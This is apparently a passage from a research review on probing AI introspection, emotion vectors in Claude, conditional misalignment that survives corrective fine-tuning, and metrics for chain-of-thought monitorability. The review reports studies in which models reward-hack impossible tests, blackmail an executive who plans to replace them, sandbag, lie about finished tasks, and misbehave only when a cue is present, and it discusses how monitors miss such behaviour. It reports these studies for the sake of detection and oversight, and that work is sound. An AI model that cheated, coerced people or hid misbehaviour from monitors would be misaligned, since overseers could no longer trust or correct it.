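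The effect in Olmo is also small. If half the trials contain an injection, someone who believes the DPO checkpoint's answers will be right about 55% of the time, and someone who knows to reverse the SFT checkpoint's answers will be right about 56% of the time. The SFT checkpoint's answers may be worse than chance partly because the judge counted incoherent answers as "no" and a strong injection can garble an answer. The clearest change in Olmo is that a "yes" became evidence for an injection instead of against it. The gain in Gemma was much larger, but DPO on the Gemma base model reproduced only 4.6 of the official tuned model's 38.2 points.

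### How the tuned model arrives at "no"

Macar and colleagues traced the answer inside Gemma using transcoders, networks that imitate part of a layer with features that are easier to interpret. They found two groups of features. The "gates", in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "no" and are most active when there is no injection. The hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" lie mostly just after the injection layer. Each one responds to a disturbance in a particular direction and weakens the gates. If the gates become weak enough, the model answers "yes".

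Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate values from an injected run into a normal one, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

The main gate responded much less to injections in the base model. This suggests that post-training developed the gates, though the base model might use other features for the same purpose. Replacing the output of whole layers, a test that does not depend on which features are chosen, also revealed no critical layer in the base model.

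Post-training also teaches assistants to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this prevented some correct reports. When they removed the refusal direction, which controls whether a model declines a request, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Removing the refusal direction may have only lowered the model's threshold for reporting an injection, without making the two states easier to tell apart internally. Suppose the model computes a score for "something is unusual", with equally wide bell curves for normal and injected trials, and answers "yes" above some threshold. The detection rate of 63.8% and false alarm rate of 7.3% after removal then imply an AUROC of about 0.90. With the same curves, a threshold strict enough to detect only 10.8% of injections would give a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, which is hard to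 distinguish from the 0% observed with the direction in place. If the direction only raised the threshold, a monitor with access to the graded score would lose nothing, but one with access only to the "yes" or "no" answers would miss most injections.

Two further experiments show that tuned models can report more than they do by default. In the first, the researchers trained five tuned models to prefer answers that affirm some functional counterpart of inner states. Detection at strength 2 improved in all five, with few false alarms, whereas training on an emotional style produced many false alarms. In the second, they trained a single vector on the detection task itself and added it permanently to Gemma. This raised detection of new concepts by 75 points without any false alarms. The result shows that the information was available, but it doesn't show that post-training had suppressed it.

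The evidence for suppression is strongest in Gemma. In Olmo, removing the refusal direction made almost no difference on average at strength 2, and the largest gain at any setting was 14.6 points.

### A general push towards "yes"

A model may also answer "yes" without detecting anything. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much each injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no". A strong injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises correlated at 0.999. The apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% therefore came entirely from injections pushing the model towards "yes" on any question.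 The same group confirmed this in the same model in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026).

The result for Gemma is harder to explain by such a push. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led to detection, which could not happen if detection depended only on how far the activations moved along one "yes" direction. However, an injection that weakened a default "no" on every question could still produce this result, so questions with known answers are a more direct control.

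Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran such controls on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injection did little to push the models towards "yes" on plain questions whose answer is clearly "no", but it had more effect on questions worded more like the injection prompt. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. But at the layers where this bias towards "yes" was low, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of the absurd claims. Some real sensitivity to injection therefore seems to remain, though a raw detection rate overstates it.

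The models may also be detecting something quite unspecific. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen reported injections up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models probably detect that something is unusual, not that anyone has altered their activations.

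These objections matter more for claims about introspection than for monitoring. If an injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general, anyone who can read the token probabilities and knows their normal values can still detect it, even with an unrelated question such as one about breathing underwater. But a monitor that takes the model's report at face value may mistake an odd prompt for tampering, or a general bias towards "yes" for the model detecting an injection.

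### Locating the injection without post-training

Asking the model where a concept was injected, instead of whether one was, avoids the push towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, using the same Llama model whose yes-or-no answers were uninformative. At the best setting, in an early layer, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Accuracy fell to chance when the concept was injected beyond layer 8.

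A base model can also report something about an injection, so post-training isn't necessary for this. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the Olmo 3 32B base model nine sentences and injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation into one of them. When they injected it at the first layer, the model picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, and a probe did so 99.1% of the time. When they injected it six layers later, the model's accuracy was only 37.7%. Given these results, what Macar and colleagues found to emerge in post-training is better described as a reliable yes-or-no answer than as access to the state.

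Rubin and colleagues also found that, long before post-training, a probe could locate the injection in the model's activations when the model couldn't report it. After 8.4 billion tokens of base training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). A probe reached 37.2% even in a network with random weights. A model's answers can therefore fail to reveal a state in its activations simply because the model hasn't learned to report it.

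### A signal that fades in the last layers

Other work suggests that a tuned model's "no" can hide a strong signal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection, so it had to rely on what it had stored about the earlier text. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%.

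They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to intermediate activations, to see which tokens were most probable at earlier layers. The difference between injected and normal runs appeared around layer 48 and was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" could approach 100%. It shrank sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, injection often multiplied the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by 10 to 1,000, and the late layers suppressed this increase. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injection lowered this ratio, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the pattern.

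A monitor may be able to recover some of this signal by changing the prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the Qwen model a document arguing that models can introspect, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and to 0.8% without one. But the document lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. In the Qwen model, vaguely asking whether some concept seemed salient, after meaningless filler text, worked better than the document, with an accuracy of 84%.

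Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the fading: post-training may discourage claims of unusual abilities, such claims may already be improbable after base training, or the model may fall back on "no" because the question is so unfamiliar. They tested none of these and did not run a base model. The results with Gemma's refusal direction make the first explanation plausible, but Rubin and colleagues' base-model results show that activations and answers can diverge without post-training.

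Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, show how a model can carry a signal without reporting it. They injected concepts at one of ten positions in three small tuned models, which had to name the position or answer "none". A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which one. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal values, the models tended to answer "none" even if the later heads still supplied the position. They scored only the first token, so they needed no judge, but they too tested only tuned models.

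### Building 171 emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) set states that could matter more for safety than thoughts about bread. They looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work.

They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and thoughts. For each story, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards. The vector for an emotion is then

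v(emotion) = average over its stories − average over all emotions.

Finally, they removed from every vector the directions that explained half the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The emotion vectors respond to more than vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed the vectors' activity. They track whichever emotion is most relevant to the text at that point, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story, rather than a lasting mood.

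Representations like these don't depend on post-training. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. As in Claude, the main direction of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and it explained nearly the same share of the variance (26.7%, compared with about 27% in Claude). Hollowell did not test steering or a tuned Gemma. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changes behaviour even in models with 124 million parameters.

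### Emotion vectors before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues measured how active each emotion vector was in the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before the assistant begins to answer. They used neutral prompts and challenging ones, such as one from a user who has cut off friends and family to talk to the AI. The two versions' emotion vector activations had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones.

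Post-training raised vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered ones such as "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes were similar on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90.

If post-training adds the same shift s to the activations for every prompt, the difference between two prompts stays the same:

(a₁ + s) − (a₂ + s) = a₁ − a₂.

A probe with an adjusted threshold could then separate the prompts as well as before. The correlation of 0.90 is consistent with this, which is evidence against the idea that post-training merges emotional states. The evidence is indirect, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes, which were somewhat larger on challenging prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues also used the same vectors for both versions of the model and assumed that the vectors had kept their meaning. The harm direction in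 Gemma 3 turned by 73° during instruction tuning, so this assumption can fail.

Some of the emotional changes from post-training were visible in the answers rather than hidden. When a user asked how Claude felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base model wrote that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. The post-trained model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" vector was much more active than in the base model.

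### Reward hacking without emotional language

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by giving Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude could say that the tests were impossible to pass honestly, or it could write code that passed them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Steering strengths here are fractions of the average length of the activations.

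| | Vector suppressed (−0.1) | Vector strengthened (+0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate": reward hacking | about 5% | about 70% |
| "Calm": reward hacking | about 65% | about 10% |

The 5% is a steered rate too, so the table doesn't compare steering with normal behaviour. On one task, which required adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast, Claude cheated 30% of the time without steering. Steering with the "desperate" vector at a strength of +0.05 raised this to 100%, and a strength of −0.05 lowered it to 0%.

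Sofroniew and colleagues print two transcripts from this task in which Claude cheats. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, the reasoning stayed composed. Claude noted that one test was too slow and that the test lists rose in regular steps, then wrote a formula that works only for such lists. When they suppressed the "calm" vector, Claude cheated in much the same way, but its reasoning included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT" and a question in capitals about whether it was supposed to cheat.

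A state can therefore change what a model does without leaving emotional language in its reasoning. The text can still carry information about the state. Suppose someone monitoring Claude knows that it cheats 70% of the time with the "desperate" vector strengthened and 5% of the time with it suppressed, and that the two conditions are equally common. By guessing "strengthened" whenever Claude cheats and "suppressed" otherwise, they would be right 82.5% of the time. In practice they wouldn't know these rates, and a model can cheat for many other reasons.

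The vector sometimes leaves visible signs in the text. In another test, an AI assistant learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him 22% of the time without steering and 72% with the "desperate" vector at +0.05, and the steered reasoning became increasingly frantic. Whether the state shows in the text depends on the task as well as the vector, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that visible signs generally increase with steering strength.

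These experiments don't show that post-training hid the state, because the researchers steered only post-trained models. The base model's reasoning might have been just as composed. People rarely express despair when they write about adding up lists, so the calm tone could come from the base model's training text. To find out, someone would have to apply the same steering to checkpoints from before and after each stage, then have readers who don't know which is which look for signs of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might teach it to conceal them, but they don't claim to have observed this.

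### Emotions or concepts of emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues call their findings "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that are modelled on how people act when they have an emotion and are driven by these representations. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even this term goes too far. They argue that emotions both help a person interpret a situation and reorganise how the person responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while.

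They see partial support for the first function, since Claude's representations respond to the meaning of a situation. But they point out that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so one fixed vector for each emotion looks more like a learned concept than an emotional process. On the second, they argue that the vectors influence the output like any other feature of the context. Every token passes through the same fixed sequence of computations, with no narrowing of attention and no lasting change in how the model weighs new information.

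The argument from the fixed sequence is weaker than the rest. What a model attends to depends on its activations, so steering with "desperate" could well narrow its attention to the failing test. Sofroniew and colleagues' behavioural results can't show whether it does. The lack of persistence is better supported, because the vectors track the emotion at each point in the text, although a model can still attend to earlier tokens.

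For a monitor, the effect on reward hacking is the same whether or not the state is an emotion, but the distinction affects how to interpret the calm transcript. If "desperate" were a state like human despair, its absence from the reasoning would suggest that something had kept it out. The vector may instead encode a concept that makes drastic solutions more likely, as Goldenberg and Gross's reading suggests, in which case there may have been no feeling for the text to express.

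## Models that pass safety tests after corrective fine-tuning

A steering experiment compares two states of one model. A safety tester may instead have to compare two models that give the same answers, one of which went through bad training that its developers later tried to correct. The tester then wants to detect a lasting property of the weights, which may affect the answers only in certain contexts.

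### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on bad data makes a model misbehave broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance.

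On standard tests, the misbehaviour looks easy to remove. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports low misalignment rates in three open models after training on most kinds of corrective data.

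Corrective fine-tuning may work quickly partly because of surface features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. Misbehaviour dropped sharply after 40 examples of sound advice, and it didn't return when training on the risky advice resumed. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the corrected model could become misaligned again.

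### Misbehaviour behind a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrected models still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. They asked eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each from three separately trained copies of every model. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. This format resembles the insecure code but is harmless in itself, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

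The corrective data consisted of helpful, harmless and honest chat answers written by GPT-4.1. In some runs the researchers mixed these chats with the insecure code, and in others they trained on the code first and then the chats.

| Training data | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% chats | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% chats | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
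| GPT-4.1: 20% insecure code, 80% chats | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1: 90% insecure code, 10% chats | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 chats | near 0% | 0.41% |

The models trained on a mix of insecure code and good chats are the clearest case of hidden misalignment. A small share of good chats was enough for them to pass the standard test, but when the cue was present, between a fifth and two fifths of their answers were misaligned. The cue triggered some misbehaviour even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

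Corrective fine-tuning on 10,000 chats removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misaligned answers, both with and without the cue, which is a much better result than the paper's framing suggests. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the cue still made misaligned answers ten times more common, but that amounts to about ten misaligned answers with the cue and one without it, out of 2,400 in each condition. The cue also had an effect in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, where the effect persisted after about 43,000 chats.

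The order of training probably explains much of the difference. In a mixed run, the model lowers its loss by giving bad answers to coding requests and good answers to chats, so training rewards it for telling the two contexts apart. When the chats come last, training no longer rewards the bad coding answers.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on data in which 20% of the examples were fish recipes that contained poison and the rest were safe recipes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The misalignment was less well hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned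 answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

### Inoculation and on-policy training

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the damage while a model is being trained on examples of bad behaviour. The developer adds a prompt to the examples that makes the behaviour look requested or acceptable, so that the model learns to behave this way only when given that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt can then become a cue for the bad behaviour.

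One test used a dataset of 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 trained on this data without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the special format of the 90 answers. Most copies trained with an inoculation prompt, an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying, did so in at most 1% of answers. Restoring that instruction at test time raised the rate to close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in many cases. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases worked, so a tester can't predict from one case how closely a cue must resemble the inoculation prompt to have an effect.

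These models learned from answers that other models or people had written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned it on those answers. With the same prompt at test time, it gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

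Including written reasoning in the training data reduced DeepSeek's rate with the cue from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning explains away the wrong answers, as an inoculation prompt does. That can account for only part of the drop, because the rate was 6.3% when they trained on the same answers without the reasoning.

### Chat tests and agentic tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar split in a more realistic setting. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training with RLHF on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment on chat-like tests to zero. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in several steps. That is the highest figure among several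 tests, but it is far more than remained in GPT-4o after 10,000 chats.

Here the cue is agentic work in general, which people increasingly use these models for. A tester can find the problem by including agentic tasks, without having to guess a strange phrase. Developers can also broaden the safety training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) lists this among the measures that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues.

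Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in the same setting. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so this figure doesn't show how the models would behave if they received a similar prompt in use. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, confirmed the benefit in Llama 3.3 70B. Their inoculated models learned to cheat but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no benefit.

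Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when asked and defended it in debate. Yet after learning to cheat, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models not trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). The model's stated attitude was therefore a poor guide to how later training would change it.

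### Traces in the activations without the cue

A corrected model has different weights from a model that never had the bad training, so its activations almost certainly differ too. The practical question is whether anyone can recognise what the difference means when the prompt contains no cue.

Minder, who led the earlier work on crosscoders, and another team looked for such differences in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025), they ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and computed, for each of the first five tokens,

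δ = average of (fine-tuned activations − original activations).

They then identified the words that δ makes more likely, and steered the model with δ to see what it would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary" and the steered model wrote baking instructions, although the web texts were unrelated to cakes.

GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had been trained for. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original.

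| What GPT-5 received | Broad aim identified | Specific details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation traces, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation traces, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No traces, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The 91% reflects a fairly low bar, since naming the topic was usually enough. The traces alone revealed the bad data or the odd behaviour in three of the six emergently misaligned models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted a crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning, and the adapted crosscoder matched this method on 10 models.

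Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that the traces may be an artefact of the narrow fine-tuning data. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even on unrelated text. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts, GPT-5 could on average identify at most the broad topic. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace.

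This makes conditional misalignment harder to find. Mixing good data into the bad data hid the misbehaviour from the standard tests, and it also weakens the traces. The method therefore works best on models trained only on bad data, whose answers often reveal the misalignment anyway. No one has yet applied the method to the mixed models of Dubiński and colleagues, so this is an inference from two separate sets of experiments.

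Narrow training can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared 19 small models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Success rates measured on test models that have lost general knowledge could therefore be too low for some tools and too high for others.

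Token probabilities may remain more informative than activation differences when fine-tuning data is diluted with ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that the fine-tuned and original models gave to every possible next token in ordinary web text, and counted which tokens most often had the largest increases. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Small increases in a word's probability add up over thousands of contexts, even if the model never writes the word.

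Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues provide the best evidence that an internal sign can precede visible misbehaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature caused misalignment, and weakening it reduced misalignment. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code or bad health advice, the feature was clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

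In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a 5% share of insecure code is also enough to cause conditional misalignment, so the feature might reveal it without the cue. But the two teams mixed in different good data, and neither tested whether the feature predicts misbehaviour that appears only with a cue. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also already knew which feature to check, because they had picked it out of 2.1 million by studying openly misaligned models.

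A small experiment posted on an online forum in August 2026 tried to detect the hidden condition directly from a model's activations. Its author had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 helpful chats, all of which happened to contain Qwen's default system prompt. With that prompt, 5.0% of the model's answers to 26 questions were misaligned, compared with 2.1% when the prompt didn't mention Qwen (1,300 answers in each case). The author then used a tool that describes activations in words and had the descriptions scored for signs such as intended harm. Without the default prompt, the scores were indistinguishable from those of the original model. This is weak evidence that nothing was there, because almost none of the sampled answers were misaligned. With the default prompt, the descriptions did separate misaligned answers from aligned ones, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 early in the answer.

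### What a tester can learn from answers alone

Finding no misaligned answers to standard questions limits how often the model is likely to misbehave on similar questions, but gives almost no evidence about other contexts. Suppose a tester is equally likely to have the original GPT-4o or the version trained on data that was 20% insecure code, and learns only whether each answer is misaligned. Without the cue, one answer provides at most 0.002 bits of information about which model it is. With the cue, one answer provides 0.12 bits, and 12 answers from the insecure-code model have a 95% chance of including at least one that is misaligned. If only one test prompt in 1,000 contained the cue, and that model never misbehaved without it, the tester would need about 13,400 answers for the same 95% chance.

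So the choice of prompts matters far more than their number. The cue doesn't have to match the training data exactly. Questions placed in a web programming template, or preceded by a note that the user is a Python programmer, also raised misalignment in the models trained on insecure code. But the tester still has to think of trying a programming cue. For example, in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods of comparing models by their answers missed that one model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They detected only that its answers had become shorter and worse.

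Access to activations or token probabilities is most useful for suggesting what to test. If the comparison with the original model yields words about code, the tester can write coding prompts and see whether the model misbehaves. This test is needed because a trace of insecure code in the activations doesn't prove that the model will harm anyone. Developers can draw their test prompts directly from the training data.

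Training a model to describe its own changes could reduce the effort this search takes. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained add-on modules to report how fine-tuning had changed a model's safety, using 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. The modules also worked on models not used in their training. But the training labels came from standard safety benchmarks, so a model that misbehaves only when given a particular cue would have counted as unchanged.

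All these comparisons require the original model, but an outside tester often has only the finished one. The tester's main option is then to use a wider range of prompts, and the results of MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest starting with agentic tasks.

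## Measuring the loss of monitorability

To compare a model before and after training, researchers need a score that doesn't change merely because one version misbehaves more often. OpenAI has developed one for written reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, have a monitor model read another model's output and predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. They then compute

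g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cheating answers that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 80% of cheating answers and 10% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0. One that flags each answer at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25.

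The more familiar F1 score would mislead here because it depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of cheating answers and clears 99% of honest ones. If half the answers are cheating, its F1 is 0.99. If only 1% are, half of its flags are false alarms and its F1 drops to 0.66, although the monitor is no worse. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

However, g-mean² depends on how readily the monitor flags an answer. If a monitor's ratings of cheating and honest answers follow two equally wide bell curves, with an AUROC of 0.90, a threshold midway between the curves gives a g-mean² of about 0.67. On the same text, a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of honest answers catches 30% of the cheating and gives a g-mean² of 0.30.

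### Three kinds of test

In an intervention test, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint about the answer, and check whether the monitor can tell that the addition influenced the model. Usually no one can tell whether a particular answer came from the hint. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. In 100 trials with the hint, at least 60 of the 85 hinted answers are due to it. Guan and colleagues therefore require the monitor to flag only 60 of the 85. If it flags 51, they calculate a true positive rate of 51/60, or 85%.

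*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this figure is an upper limit. If 25 of the 51 flags were for answers that the model would have given anyway, the monitor caught only 26 of the 60 answers that the hint caused, or 43%. The true rate could be anywhere between 43% and 85%, and more samples won't narrow the range.

Process tests use problems with few possible solutions. Experts list the theorems any solution must use, and the monitor checks whether the reasoning shows one of them. A wrong answer may still have used the right theorem, so these tests have no clear negative cases, and Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1. A monitor that always returned yes would then score perfectly, so they also tested their monitor on hand-written negative examples.

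In outcome-property tests, a property of the result reveals the behaviour. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

Intervention tests come closest to asking about an internal state, because they concern what influenced the model and not only what it did.

### Reinforcement learning, model size and length of reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a full suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, did much better when it read only the reasoning than when it read only the actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

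Guan and colleagues tracked the score during the reinforcement learning of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both runs and then mostly levelled off, with a clear dip midway through the Codex Max run. The score largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning at this scale does not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but caution that they have only two runs. The measurements also cover only the reinforcement learning stage, so they don't show how SFT or preference training affects the score.

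Noise caused an apparent drop in the score late in the o3 run on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that they had sampled each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, then kept the questions on which the wrong answer was more common with it. If an intervention has no effect, about half the questions will pass this filter by chance. By late training the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was penalized for missing sandbagging that had not happened. They now use 60% of the samples to select questions and the other 40% to compute the score. From step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified, which was too few to report a score.

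The suite can detect real declines. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, the score dropped sharply. At first it fell mostly because the reasoning became much shorter. Later the length stabilised, but the score kept falling as the reasoning turned into filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised a second model for mentioning three particular topics, and it scored lower on only one of the 13 evaluations. A narrow loss of monitorability is therefore easy to miss without a test for the affected property.

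OpenAI studied base training by training a family of models over a hundredfold range of compute and then applying the same reinforcement learning to each. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute and slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax". The exact size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

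*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used three kinds of length pressure to train two Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 7B Think to reason more briefly. The models mostly remained monitorable. Where monitorability fell, the size of the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become, not on its absolute length.

The outlook is worse for newer models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures instead of g-mean²: how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Base models that predict text more accurately do better on the first. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to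 monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The first measure matters because a model that can do something without written reasoning may leave no trace of doing it. When Guan and colleagues gave models broken tools, some models lied about having finished the task. A model needs no reasoning to tell such a lie, and the monitor missed some of these lies because the reasoning contained no sign of them. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better base models can do more without written reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think this is already visible in OpenAI's Astra.

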